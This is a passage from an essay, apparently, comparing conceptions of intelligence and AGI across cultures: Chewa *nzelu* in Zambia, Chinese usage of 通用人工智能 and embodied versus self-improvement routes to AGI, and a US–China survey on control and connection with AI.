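A more basic objection is that a test of herbal medicine measures what children have learned, not how intelligent they are. Sternberg replies that all intelligence tests measure "developing expertise", including abstract ones, on which scores have risen steeply over a few generations. He also suggests that g may reveal more about Western patterns of schooling than about the structure of human abilities. That is a lot to conclude from one village and one unusual test, especially given the 94 non-Western samples in which Warne and Burningham found a general factor. People who believe in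 g also accept that an intelligent person may know nothing about plants.

His study of 358 schoolchildren near Bagamoyo in Tanzania is better evidence that test scores depend on experience. The children took tests of sorting, logic and asking good questions, had 5 to 10 minutes of teaching on each, and took them again. Their scores rose by more than those of 100 children who had no teaching in between. The correlation between first and second scores was only about 0.3 for the taught children, compared with 0.8 for the others. The teaching had changed how the children ranked, probably because many of them were new to this sort of test.

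### *Nzelu* and who to send on an errand

The Chewa of eastern Zambia have a word, *nzelu*, that seems to combine qualities the Luo name with separate words. Robert Serpell, a psychologist at the University of Zambia, began studying *nzelu* in the 1970s among farming families in Katete district. He followed about 50 children for fourteen years.

Serpell (2007) explains in *Cultural challenges for the design of schooling* how the interviews worked. The researchers worried that if they began with questions about school, the adults would describe a school's idea of intelligence. So they told the adults that they had come to learn how Chewa people raise children, gathered a group of children of about the same age, and described a situation from village life. In one, a woman washing clothes by the stream finds that the place where she usually dries them is muddy, and the interviewer asked which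 of the girls should be sent to look for another place. After each choice, the interviewer asked why, and pressed for another reason if the adult mentioned age or family position.

These conversations produced a set of words for judging children. Hunger for Culture's *Intelligence and Schooling*, a review of Serpell's 1993 book on the project, quotes his conclusion that *nzelu* covers roughly what English divides into wisdom, cleverness and responsibility. Chewa speakers also have separate words for cleverness, *chenjela*, and responsibility, *tumikila*, which includes being attentive, obedient, trustworthy and cooperative. The full meaning of *nzelu* seems to include both.

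Asking which child to send on an errand invites answers about reliability, and a parent in Ohio would give them too. The researchers also asked directly who had *nzelu*, which makes the finding more secure. Still, the finding would be stronger if they had asked American parents the errand questions and "intelligent" had not come up in the same way.

The adults' ratings predicted the children's later schooling and literacy to some extent. Researchers traced 46 of the young people and looked at how many grades of school they had completed and how well they could read as adults. Early scores on tests designed for local conditions predicted both outcomes better for boys than for girls, while the adults' ratings predicted them better for girls.

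The adults may have seen abilities in the girls that the tests missed. Or families may have kept a girl in school because they thought well of her, in which case the ratings helped to bring about what they predicted. The group is also so small that, if it was split evenly between boys and girls, a correlation within either half would need to exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant.

Children's test scores can match teachers' ratings of their intelligence much better than parents' ratings. In a later project in Zambia's Copperbelt, children aged four to six modelled a person in clay and got points for detail. At an urban preschool, the scores of 60 children correlated at 0.75 with their teacher's ratings of their intelligence. In a rural community, the correlation with parents' ratings was only 0.21, which could have been due to chance. Perhaps the rural parents meant something else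 by intelligence. But a teacher compares dozens of children against one standard, while each parent rated their own child, and that difference alone would make the parents' ratings a poorer match for any test.

The choice of clay also matters. In an earlier comparison, Zambian children copied shapes less well than English children with pencil and paper, equally well in clay, and better in bent wire. A researcher who used only pencils would have mistaken the English children's greater practice with them for greater ability.

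### Whose conception is it?

These are small studies, and some are old. Children who started school in Katete in 1973 are now about 60, and their grandchildren, who may have phones and relatives in the capital, might not use *nzelu* in the same way. But the finding doesn't depend on a single set of interviews. *Social Responsibility As A Dimension Of Intelligence, And As An Educational Goal* (Serpell, 2011) draws on four decades of Zambian research using several methods, and in more recent interviews, Lozi people of western Zambia also included social responsibility in their idea of intelligence.

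The people interviewed may not represent everyone, though. Most of the Lozi informants in one account were authority figures, and their description of an intelligent person included respecting and obeying elders, which teenagers might have left out.

*Is Non Conformity WEIRD* (the capitals stand for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) interprets such answers less favourably. It groups *nzelu* with ideas of intelligence elsewhere, including among the Kokwet of Kenya, that reward children for conforming. "Responsibility" can mean caring for others or doing as one is told, and the Chewa word *tumikila* covers some of each. The difference matters for AI because a perfectly obedient machine would help people do harm as readily as it would help them do good.

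Schooling seems to change people's idea of intelligence as well as their test scores. When a researcher asked Ganda people in Uganda about *obugezi*, their closest word to intelligence, rural villagers described it as slow and urban schoolteachers described it as fast. Some rural ideas of intelligence do include quickness, such as those of the Kokwet and the Lozi elders. Anyone who cites "African" views of intelligence as a reason to remove speed tests from a definition of AGI would have to explain why so many Africans value speed.

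Children's work may explain some of the remaining difference. In farming households, children carry water, mind animals and take messages, so an unreliable child causes problems for the family every day. If that is why these families count responsibility as part of intelligence, they might change their minds after a generation of office work, and the difference would have come more from livelihood than from culture.

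### Americans also count social competence

The contrast with the West is weaker than it first appears, because African villagers are often compared with Western psychologists rather than ordinary Westerners. *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980) reports experiments in which Americans in a college library, outside a supermarket and at a railway station listed behaviours typical of intelligence. Their answers fell into three groups: practical problem solving, verbal ability and social competence. So these Americans, like Luo villagers, had a broader idea of intelligence than the designers of intelligence tests.

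Conceptions of intelligence also vary within a single American city. Sternberg reports that they differed between ethnic groups among 359 parents in San Jose, California, and that children did better at school the more closely their parents' conception matched their teachers'.

American and Chewa ideas of intelligence probably still differ somewhat. Research on lay ideas in the West suggests that people there count social skill as part of intelligence but treat cognitive capacity as its surest sign. Social competence is also different from responsibility. Measuring how much American and Chewa ideas differ would require putting the same questions to villagers in Katete and shoppers in Connecticut, but the studies described here used different questions in each place.

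### From a child to a machine

African writers on AGI have recently drawn directly on this research. They cite the Zambian view that intelligence includes social responsibility, argue that AI has inherited a Western preference for abstract reasoning, and conclude that a "superintelligence" built to surpass that standard would be unintelligent by social and practical standards. Some of their objections don't depend on how intelligence is defined, such as those to children mining minerals for electronics in Congo and to the low pay for much of the African work behind AI.

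The argument about intelligence is less secure because it treats a few peoples' conceptions as an African worldview, though the Luo and Chewa findings differ. A Dholuo speaker could say without contradiction that a machine has *rieko* but not *luoro*.

*Nzelu* gives the argument its best case, but even there it has to assume that someone with no sense of responsibility has no *nzelu*, and not just less of it. The revised test in the previous section added responsibility to the other abilities, so a system without any could still score 85. Suppose *nzelu* works by multiplication instead:

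*nzelu* = cleverness × responsibility

If cleverness and responsibility are each scored from 0 to 1 and then multiplied, a brilliant machine with no responsibility scores 1 × 0 = 0. The interviews show that both qualities matter, but they don't show how the two combine. One piece of evidence against multiplication is that most of the Katete pupils who failed to get into secondary school blamed themselves and said they lacked *nzelu*. They are unlikely to have all meant that they were irresponsible, so in that setting the word seems to have meant something closer to cleverness.

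The argument also depends on applying a standard for children to machines. The Chewa standard might seem as irrelevant to a chatbot that answers quiz questions as it is to a pocket calculator. It seems more relevant to an AI agent that someone sends to pay a bill or negotiate with a supplier, because the sender has to judge, much as the woman by the stream does, whether the agent will notice what is needed and can be trusted out of sight.

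Finally, *nzelu* has to be the word people would use for the "intelligence" in AGI. A translator might prefer *chenjela* or keep the English abbreviation. No one seems to have asked Chewa speakers which they would choose, or whether a machine can have *nzelu*.

### Is the disagreement only about words?

A system could outperform people at every mental task and still cheat whoever relies on it. Most English speakers would call it intelligent and bad. If *nzelu* does require responsibility, a Chewa speaker would say that the system has *chenjela* but lacks *nzelu*. The two speakers agree about everything the system does. On this view they have no real dispute, because English has separate words for two things that *nzelu* joins, and each speaker can describe the system in the other's terms.

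Long before anyone applied this reply to AI, psychologists raised a version of it. They suggested that Chewa adults value intelligence plus cooperation, and that psychologists need only measure the first. Serpell (1990), in *Audience Culture and Psychological Explanation*, answers with a comparison from language learning. Pitch distinguishes words in Hokkien, a Chinese language, but not in English, so English speakers often hear Hokkien as "sing-song" and mistake part of the word for decoration. Someone who treats the social side of *nzelu* as "cooperation", separate from intelligence, may be making the same mistake. Serpell allows that a definition without the social side could be "refined", but calls it "impoverished" if the theorist's own culture is the only reason for leaving that side out.

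The comparison is a good argument against translating *nzelu* as "intelligence" and then dropping the parts of its meaning that don't fit, but it doesn't show that the English word is defective. A Chewa speaker who took "intelligent" to imply "trustworthy" would be making the Hokkien mistake in the other direction, which could have serious consequences if the word described a machine.

Serpell's second answer is that the difference lies in what people do as well as in what they say. Words for mental qualities get their meaning from social practices. For *nzelu*, these include giving children tasks that the household depends on. For "intelligence", they include exams and selection for jobs. He concludes that a psychology for rural Chewa society needs "a theory of *nzelu*, not a theory of intelligence".

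This seems right as far as it goes, but a partly verbal dispute can still have consequences. Zambia selects pupils for a limited number of secondary school places by examination. Researchers there have proposed that parents, neighbours and classmates should also report on a pupil's conduct. If the examiners agreed, some places would go to different children, even if everyone agreed on which pupils were clever and which were responsible. Similarly, a company and a ministry might disagree about whether to pay for an AI system or let it run a clinic. Agreeing on what they mean by "intelligence" would settle their disagreement about what the system is like, but not about what people should want from one. That is a dispute about values, which two people in Boston could also have.

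In *Culture-Sensitive Communication in Applied Developmental Research*, Serpell (2021) no longer looks for a theory of child development that fits everyone. He thinks researchers should help people with different ideas reach an understanding without forcing it on any of them, and he describes three ways to do this. In "bridging", each side tolerates the other's way of doing things. In "coordination", each recognises what the other does well, and in "fusion" they combine the two. For AGI, bridging would let Chewa speakers keep their concept of *nzelu* while engineers keep their benchmarks. Under coordination, laboratories might test reasoning while the people who will depend on a system judge whether it is reliable. Fusion would include responsibility in a shared definition.

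Fusion is the most ambitious of these and faces a practical problem that Kenya has already encountered. In the 1970s, Kenya's education ministry rewrote the primary school leaving exam to reward a wider range of skills, including reasoning and imaginative writing. Some teachers responded by drilling pupils in set routines for answering the new questions. A test of responsibility would be at least as easy to coach for, whether the candidate was a pupil or a machine. The adults in Katete had an advantage over any examiner because they were judging children they knew from everyday life.

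## China: one term for AGI and a different expected route to it

Unlike Chewa speakers, Chinese researchers and officials have long had an agreed term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*). Specialists on China disagree about whether it means what an American engineer means by AGI, and about whether Chinese researchers expect to reach AGI through robots and the physical world instead of through software that writes better software.

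### Two readings of the term

The computer scientist Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as "AGI" in the early 2000s. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order, "general artificial intelligence", but kept "AGI" because people might misconstrue "GAI". William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, gave this account to Kuo, who interviews policy specialists for The Diplomat.

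The Chinese word order encourages readers to think of general-purpose AI, because 通用 describes "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) as a whole. The English phrase suggests an artificial version of something people already have, general intelligence. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined hundreds of Chinese documents for *China's Advanced AI Research* and concluded that the term referred to more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human ability, match it or exceed it. They thought the Chinese word order was better because it avoids treating human intelligence as the goal. Chinese writers can also use the English order (人工通用智能), but the researchers found this much less common and hoped it wouldn't catch on.

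CSET's translators followed this reading in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025), an interview with the computer scientist Zhu Song-Chun. They translated the term as "general purpose artificial intelligence" and explained in a note that Chinese writers usually use it to mean broadly capable AI.

Hannas and Chang gave Kuo a different answer. Their team had by then studied thousands of Chinese documents, and they said that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often printing "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They wanted to "put that issue to rest" because they thought both countries were talking about the same endgame.

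These two findings don't necessarily conflict. Writers who use the two terms interchangeably think they mean the same thing, but this doesn't show what they take that meaning to be. Chinese writers might use "AGI" as loosely as 通用人工智能. CSET's own usage has also changed. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues rejected the link with human-level intelligence, but CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (January 2025) defines general AI as AI that replicates or exceeds most human cognitive skills. A better test would be to collect passages in which Chinese writers say whether a particular system qualifies, and see what standard they apply.

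### An AGI wiki with little about AGI

Chinese speakers who use the English abbreviation "AGI" don't necessarily mean what English speakers mean by it. The best evidence comes from a Chinese wiki called "Way to AGI", which volunteers started in April 2023 and which has since had more than 2 million visitors. In *Inside China’s Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian looked for what its users mean by AGI. Among hundreds of documents, she found only two articles about the concept, both by the same author and mostly about business trends.

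Most of the wiki is practical. Beginners learn how to subscribe to ChatGPT, build a simple chatbot without writing code and try to sell it. Some "AI pros" use the free lessons to recruit customers for courses costing up to 5,000 yuan (about $700). The recommended reading is mostly American. Of the 129 foreign sources, Qian counted three that focus explicitly on AGI, while about a third of the starred ones focus on investment. She concludes that for these hobbyists, "AGI" stands for the glamour of Western technology and the hope of quick money.

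Qian worked largely alone and used an AI model for the first sorting of the sources, so her percentages are rough. The study also has no American comparison group, but her background figures include the membership of two forums on the American site Reddit. In September 2025, r/ChatGPT had 11.2 million members and r/agi had 82,000. These figures suggest that hobbyists in both countries may care much more about using AI than about AGI, in which case the wiki shows a difference between hobbyists and researchers rather than between China and America.

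### What Beijing wrote in 2017 and 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, used 通用人工智能 in its 2017 plan for AI, in the phrase "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from October 2025, treats the phrase as proof that general intelligence was a research target from the start, but also says that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks that readers in 2017 could safely take the term to mean general-purpose AI. The plan's wording fits her reading because it makes no comparison with people.

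Local governments then used the term in both senses. In 2020 the city of Beijing backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence under Zhu. The institute's task was to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, which is close to AGI in the English sense. In 2023 Inner Mongolia held a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" for more than 120 businesses, and Anhui province held a similar one with subsidies for some winners. These competitions were for new business applications, so they seem to have used the term in a sense closer to general-purpose AI.

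The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is harder to read that way. In Qian's translation, the government encourages work on several kinds of AI, including embodied AI, and says it will "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". In the next sentence, it promotes "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型) alongside models for particular industries. Qian argues that 通用人工智能 can no longer safely be read as just general-purpose AI, because the plan treats AGI and general-purpose models as separate tracks.

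Her argument is good but not conclusive. The plan does imply that today's large models are not yet 通用人工智能, since it calls for exploring pathways to it. But the goal could still be a more capable and flexible AI that isn't defined in relation to human ability. The passage Qian quotes doesn't define 通用人工智能, and 通用 appears in both terms.

### The embodied loop

Qian's larger claim is that many Chinese researchers expect AI to reach human-level intelligence by acting in the physical world and learning from what happens. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), described this most clearly, as a brain that gains "hands and feet" and then learns from using them.

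The loop has four steps. The system first takes in several kinds of input, such as text, images, sound and touch. It then uses a world model, an internal simulation that predicts how its surroundings will change in response to an action, whereas a language model predicts the next word. Next, a robot or other body carries out the action. Finally, the system compares what happened with what it predicted and retrains on the result.

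Suppose a robot has to slide a cup across a table. Its world model predicts that a gentle push will move the cup 10 centimetres, but the table is sticky and the cup moves only 4. That error gives the robot information it might never have found in text, and after many such errors on many surfaces it should predict better. Wu Yongming, chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, argues for this kind of learning on the grounds that an AI can't keep improving on a fixed collection of data, which contains only what people have already expressed.

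Few of the people Qian cites hold the whole theory. The table also includes two company founders, whose views come from other sources and who expect embodiment to come later.

| Person | Position | What they emphasise | Where the body comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Peng | Chief executive, Z.ai | The whole loop | Acts on the world and returns the feedback that retrains the system |
| Zhang Bo | Professor, Tsinghua University | Thinking cannot be separated from body and surroundings | The last of three stages on the road to AGI |
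| Zhu Song-Chun | Director, Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | Values and learning from little data | A precondition for AGI |
| Andrew Yao | Computer scientist, Turing Award winner | Large models as the foundation | Crucial for understanding the physical world |
| Tang Jie | Founder, Z.ai | Combining the senses, memory | After AI can finish long tasks on a computer |
| Liang Wenfeng | Founder, DeepSeek | Learning continually | After AI can improve itself |

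Zhang Bo began working on embodied AI in the 1980s. The first two stages of his route to AGI are language models interacting with people and AI agents interacting with a virtual world. Yao agrees that bodies matter but thinks all later advances, including those in embodied AI, will depend on large models.

Zhu differs from the others most in what he wants a general AI to be. He told Yuan that it must handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing (眼里有活儿, roughly "having an eye for work"), and act from values instead of being passively driven by data. This kind of noticing resembles what Chewa adults look for when choosing a child to send on an errand. Zhu's Tong Test, which he modelled on tests of infant development, grades a system on its values as well as its abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left both values and physical skill out of their 100-point score.

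"Embodied" can also describe AI without a robot body. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a project in which the AI's surroundings are a city of many millions and a simulation of it. An institute there, with Zhu as chief scientist, has built a "social simulator" that models people and public services. Its stated aim is to help officials govern, but Hannas and colleagues say its developers also expect AI to grow more intelligent by interacting with this world. They interpret the values in Zhu's programme as partly a way to protect the Communist Party's priorities. Zhu himself speaks of balancing "heart" and "logic".

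Qian reports that by early 2026, Alibaba and the financial technology company Ant Group had released "brains" for robots, and local governments were paying for training centres where hundreds of robots practised everyday tasks. People steered some of these robots by remote control to collect data about the physical world, but the robots were not yet learning independently from their own actions.

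### Self-improvement through code

Qian contrasts this with recursive self-improvement, which she calls the dominant theory of how to build AGI in American frontier laboratories. It is also a loop, but it can run entirely in a data centre: AI agents write code and run experiments that produce a better model, which then does the same work faster. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that within 6 to 12 months AI could do most of what software engineers do. Sam Altman of OpenAI aimed to have AI in 2028 that could build its next generation without help.

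Chinese companies are doing much the same work. In February 2026, MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that feeds records of agents' work back into training, and said it had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian regards both as attempts at recursive self-improvement, though neither organisation used the phrase. She explains that automating coding is useful whatever a laboratory believes about AGI, so it can follow the American route without accepting the theory behind it.

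A high share of AI-written code is weak evidence that AI is improving itself. If engineers still decide what to build and which results to trust, AI has sped up the company's work but isn't yet improving itself without them. The same caution applies to American laboratories. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to the Chinese company Tencent, said that Anthropic's Claude had written 95% of the code for its own project. He called this a form of self-learning, but said the change was gradual rather than sudden, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

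The same transcript shows both routes mixing within one company. Tang Jie, who founded Z.ai, said AI should first combine the senses, then finish long tasks on phones and computers, and "only then" enter the physical world. He also said the company had chosen to concentrate on coding and reasoning. In his chief executive's loop, AI needs hands and feet to learn, but in Tang's sequence it can make much of its progress without them.

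By September 2026, Chinese companies were also using the American vocabulary more openly. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that some Chinese laboratories talked about unleashing recursive self-improvement on earnings calls (*How China Thinks About AI*, 2026). He called himself an outlier for thinking Chinese firms were so focused on it. Thompson adds that Chinese researchers were publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without people. Qian's claim that Chinese laboratories do this work without naming it is probably less true now than when she made it.

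### Liang Wenfeng puts the body last

DeepSeek, the Chinese company best known abroad for pursuing AGI, is the strongest counterexample to the idea that China has a single expected route to AGI. In July 2026, a transcript of founder Liang Wenfeng's May meeting with investors spread across Chinese social media. DeepSeek did not confirm that the transcript was authentic (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), and Bloomberg had not verified it.

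There are good reasons to take the leak seriously. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng discuss in a closed meeting of 3 hours and 44 minutes?"), obtained the transcript and confirmed its contents with an institution that invested in DeepSeek. Fortune (2026) carried a report that DeepSeek had paused a new round of fundraising partly because Liang was frustrated by online accounts of his remarks. In June, before the leak, a source told the South China Morning Post that Liang had repeatedly stressed his commitment to AGI at a meeting with investors in May.

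In the transcript, Liang compares progress to a staircase. The step for 2025 was reasoning at length before answering, and the step for 2026 is agents, above all coding agents. The next step is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as people do. He expects that a model with this ability will be able to do everything people can, including developing its own successor. He expects embodied AI, which could do housework and look after the elderly, only after AI has begun to improve itself.

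Liang treats the body as a result of general intelligence, whereas in Zhang Peng's loop it is a cause, because the system learns from using it. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026) ("What did Liang Wenfeng say at the four-hour investor meeting?"), from the outlet behind elsewhere, reports that he leaves world models off DeepSeek's "main line" because he thinks they have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence. He describes multimodality, the ability to handle images and sound as well as text, as useful for products but only a component. Yet he also thinks intelligence may eventually take a physical body, because in his view ordinary people need labour rather than a computer.

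This corrects part of Qian's account. She wrote that DeepSeek focuses on multimodality, citing Liang's 2025 statement that it was one of three routes the company was betting on. Either he changed his mind or he had always considered it a lesser bet. DeepSeek's order also looks a lot like the American one. Liang says the company first aims to make its models useful to its own developers, which he calls the fastest way to AGI.

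Liang and Zhang Bo may also disagree about what counts as AGI, not only how to reach it. By Liang's account, a system that outperforms people at everything they do on a computer but has never moved an object might already be able to do everything people can do, whereas it would still have a stage to go on Zhang's route. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues fits Liang's view here, while Wozniak's test of making coffee in a stranger's kitchen fits Zhang's.

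### Is it intellectual tradition?

Chinese researchers may favor the embodied route because they have a different idea of what intelligence is. The dates give this some support. Zhang Bo's work on embodied AI goes back about 40 years, and Zhu's institute opened in 2020, so neither researcher adopted the idea in response to the first broad US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which came in 2022.

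Zhu makes the cultural claim himself. He told Yuan that China should "create world-class technology through Chinese thought", and he traces the mechanism of intelligence to "subjective idealism", a philosophy that gives priority to the mind. But his approach may owe as much to California as to China. Before moving to China in 2020, he was a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, where the American military helped to fund his research. Hannas and colleagues also point to a 2024 doctoral thesis from that university, co-supervised by Zhu, which argues for embodiment as a path to AGI.

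American work on world models makes it even less likely that this tradition is purely Chinese. Google DeepMind is building them, and so is World Labs, which Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li co-founded. Qian acknowledges this but says that many Chinese researchers see a world model as only the brain that makes the next step possible.

Her comparison is also uneven, because she quotes Chinese professors and institute directors as well as chief executives, but on the American side mostly describes frontier laboratories. The comparison of African villagers with Western psychologists has a similar problem. Professors are freer than companies to plan for a loop that takes decades to close. In her own examples, the senior academics talk most about embodiment, while MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, are all investing more in coding agents. Comparing professors with professors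 and companies with companies might remove much of the contrast between the two countries.

Culture could also explain why Americans expect a sudden explosion of software intelligence. Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, told Thompson that science fiction, especially stories about a utopia after AGI, deeply shaped the people building AI in the West. He called this "sort of a hot take", and it is hard to test. But the American expectation needs an explanation as much as the Chinese expectation of slow, physical development.

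### Is it chips and factories?

Qian gives more weight to resources. China has few advanced chips but a strong manufacturing base, so its researchers have reason to favour the theory that robots and data from the physical world matter more than computing power. American laboratories have more chips but a weaker manufacturing base to draw on, so they have reason to think computing power matters more.

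China's shortage of computing power is severe. At the Beijing summit, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China, and said serving customers used up most of what his team had. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) ("Highlights of Liang Wenfeng's 30,000-character investor meeting"), DeepSeek has about 20,000 high-end chips or their equivalent and a twentieth of the computing power it is trying to match, and is 12 to 18 months behind the United States.

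A calculation with invented numbers shows why scarce chips might change which route looks best. Suppose each turn of either loop makes a system 5% better. With ample chips, a turn of the software loop takes a week. A turn of the physical loop takes a month, because robots need time to gather experience. After a year, the improvement is:

software loop, ample chips: 1.05^52 ≈ 12.6 times

physical loop: 1.05^12 ≈ 1.8 times

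With a twentieth of the chips, each software turn might take 20 weeks instead of one:

software loop, scarce chips: 1.05^(52/20) ≈ 1.14 times

The physical loop now does better only if it still takes a month. Manufacturing helps robots collect experience, but it doesn't help retrain their models on that experience, which also needs chips. If retraining slows down as much as the software loop does, the advantage disappears.

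Liang drew a different conclusion from the same chip shortage. He told investors that all the visible differences between China and the United States, including talent, models and applications, result from computing power. He is responding by making models that need less computing power to train and run, so that the same chips can support a larger model. He still believes that larger models will be better, and says China is far from the limit that people in Silicon Valley talk about. So a chip shortage alone can't be enough to make people believe in embodiment.

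They may still help to explain why the theory spread. Investors and officials have an obvious reason to like a theory that makes their country's products important. Two comparisons, which nobody seems to have made, would help to test this. If a shortage of chips is the cause, laboratories in Europe or India with too few chips should also favour embodiment, and Chinese companies should lose interest in it as their supply improves. If intellectual tradition matters more, Chinese researchers should keep their views when they move to a laboratory with plenty of chips.

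### Is it what the state pays for?

The Chinese government's main AI programme, "AI+", aims to use AI across the economy, in factories, science and public services. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as useful to a huge range of industries. He said that people in the United States judge every development by whether it brings AGI closer, but that China's leaders have not started from that premise.

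Given this programme, the Chinese government has good reasons to pay for robots whatever it thinks of AGI. China has a low birth rate and a shrinking workforce, and Qian suggests that officials who support embodied AI probably have these problems in mind. She also says that state-backed laboratories interpret "AI+" creatively to justify research aimed at AGI.

Scientists also influence the state. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, at a study session that Xi chaired. Zheng thinks AGI requires a machine that can sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them, as well as process data. The Five-Year Plan's list of technologies also resembles what Chinese scientists had been saying for a year or two. It is therefore difficult to credit the embodied route to the state, because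 the scientists who benefit from the policy helped supply its language.

State priorities explain some things that intellectual tradition and the chip shortage don't. Wuhan's computing centre was serving 300 companies by September 2024, and work like that can count as both industrial policy and research. But "AI+" covers software as well as robots, so it doesn't specifically favour embodiment. The most plausible account is that a few senior scientists already believed in embodiment, the chip shortage made their view more attractive, and a government that wanted robots anyway gave them money and an audience.

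### Does China pursue AGI?

The Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI has become a top priority of the Chinese Communist Party's technology planning. Some of its evidence is solid, including the Beijing institute, Beijing's 2023 measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and a programme in Shanghai in April 2025. Its evidence from the national "AI+" policy of August 2025 is much weaker. The article says that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a national benchmark, but the phrases it quotes from the policy are about AI agents, scientific models and an "intelligent economy", and none contains 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI.

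Others see less commitment to AGI. The consultancy Sinolytics wrote in *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (July 2025) that China had not officially made AGI a national goal, though the idea was gaining ground. The Five-Year Plan has since brought the term back into national policy, but only as something to "explore", and Qian notes that AGI is missing from the plan's executive summary. She calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says that China concentrates on practical problems while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions.

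CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most were about routine applications, but enough were about precursors to AGI that CSET judged China's claims about AGI genuine. Because the study defined AGI as "broadly capable" AI, this finding shows that Chinese scientists were working on more general systems, but not that they were trying to match the human mind.

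Some of this disagreement disappears when we specify who in China we mean. DeepSeek's founder has repeatedly said that the company is pursuing AGI, and Moonshot also names it as a goal. Zhu's institute pursues a version with values and a body. The national government supports research towards what it calls 通用人工智能 but puts more emphasis on using AI now. Most users of the wiki want to earn a living. The United States also has companies devoted to AGI and many people who just want a useful chatbot. At the Beijing summit, Yao Shunyu, who has worked in both countries, said that research cultures may differ more among American laboratories than between American and Chinese ones.

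The remaining disagreement about meaning could still cause disputes between governments. If China and the United States agreed to tell each other before anyone built 通用人工智能, or AGI in the English text, a Chinese official who followed Zhang Bo could honestly say that a system confined to a data centre didn't qualify, while an American official who followed OpenAI's charter might say it had qualified months earlier.

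## A survey of control and connection in the United States and China

Scientists, officials and company founders are a tiny part of China's population, and other people there may want something quite different from AI. For *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed the public in China and the United States. The survey applies to AI the theory of independent and interdependent selves, which Hazel Markus, one of the researchers, helped create. Under this theory, people who see themselves as separate from their surroundings should want control over AI, meaning that people decide what it does, while those who see themselves as part of their surroundings should care more about connection, meaning some kind of relationship with it.

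### Arrows, scenarios and forced choices

The researchers first ran a pilot study to check that the groups differed as the theory predicts. They showed people seven pictures of a person and an environment, with two arrows of varying size between them, and asked which best matched their ideal. A score of 1 meant that the environment strongly influences the person, and 7 meant the reverse. The averages were 4.47 for European Americans, 4.20 for African Americans and 3.62 for Chinese. The midpoint is 4, so the Chinese sample leaned only slightly towards the environment influencing the person. The two American groups did not differ significantly.

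In the main study, each person read a general description of AI and one of six scenarios. The imagined AI would manage a home, look after people's well-being, help a team at work, teach, protect endangered species or find faults on an assembly line. People then rated from 1 to 5 how important it is to control what this AI does, and how important it is to have "a sense of connection" with it.

They also made nine forced choices about their ideal AI, each between an option that gave AI little capacity to influence people and one that gave it more. For example, they chose between an AI without feelings and one with feelings, and between an AI that only provides care and one that also needs it.

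| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese | Share of variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 127 | 105 | 116 | |
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| High-influence options chosen | 24% | 36% | 68% | 33% |

The Chinese respondents cared less about control than the Americans did, but their average rating was still well above the midpoint of 3. They rated control and connection nearly the same, while European Americans rated control much higher than connection. Across the whole sample, people who rated control higher tended to rate connection lower, but the correlation of −0.24 was too weak to treat the two as opposite ends of one scale.

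When forced to choose, 82% of the Chinese respondents wanted AI to have feelings and 76% wanted it to have autonomy, compared with 24% and 28% of European Americans. But the Chinese sample split almost evenly on whether AI should interact with people on their terms or its own, with 52% choosing the AI's terms. This was the choice closest to a question about giving up control. The results are compatible, since a person can want an assistant to take the initiative and still want to set its limits.

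African Americans were close to European Americans on control, and not significantly different, but they cared more about connection. The gap of 0.53 points on connection between the two American groups is almost half the gap of 1.20 between European Americans and Chinese. Translation and different governments can't explain the gap between the American groups, because both answered in English and live under the same government. This gap is also a good reason not to speak of "the American view".

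### How large the differences are

The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in people's answers lies between the three groups:

share of variance = variation between groups / total variation

The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between each person's answer and the overall average. The variation between groups is the same sum with each answer replaced by the average for that person's group. For control, the published averages and spreads put the variation between groups at about 15 out of a total of 306, or 5%. The other 95% is disagreement among people in the same group.

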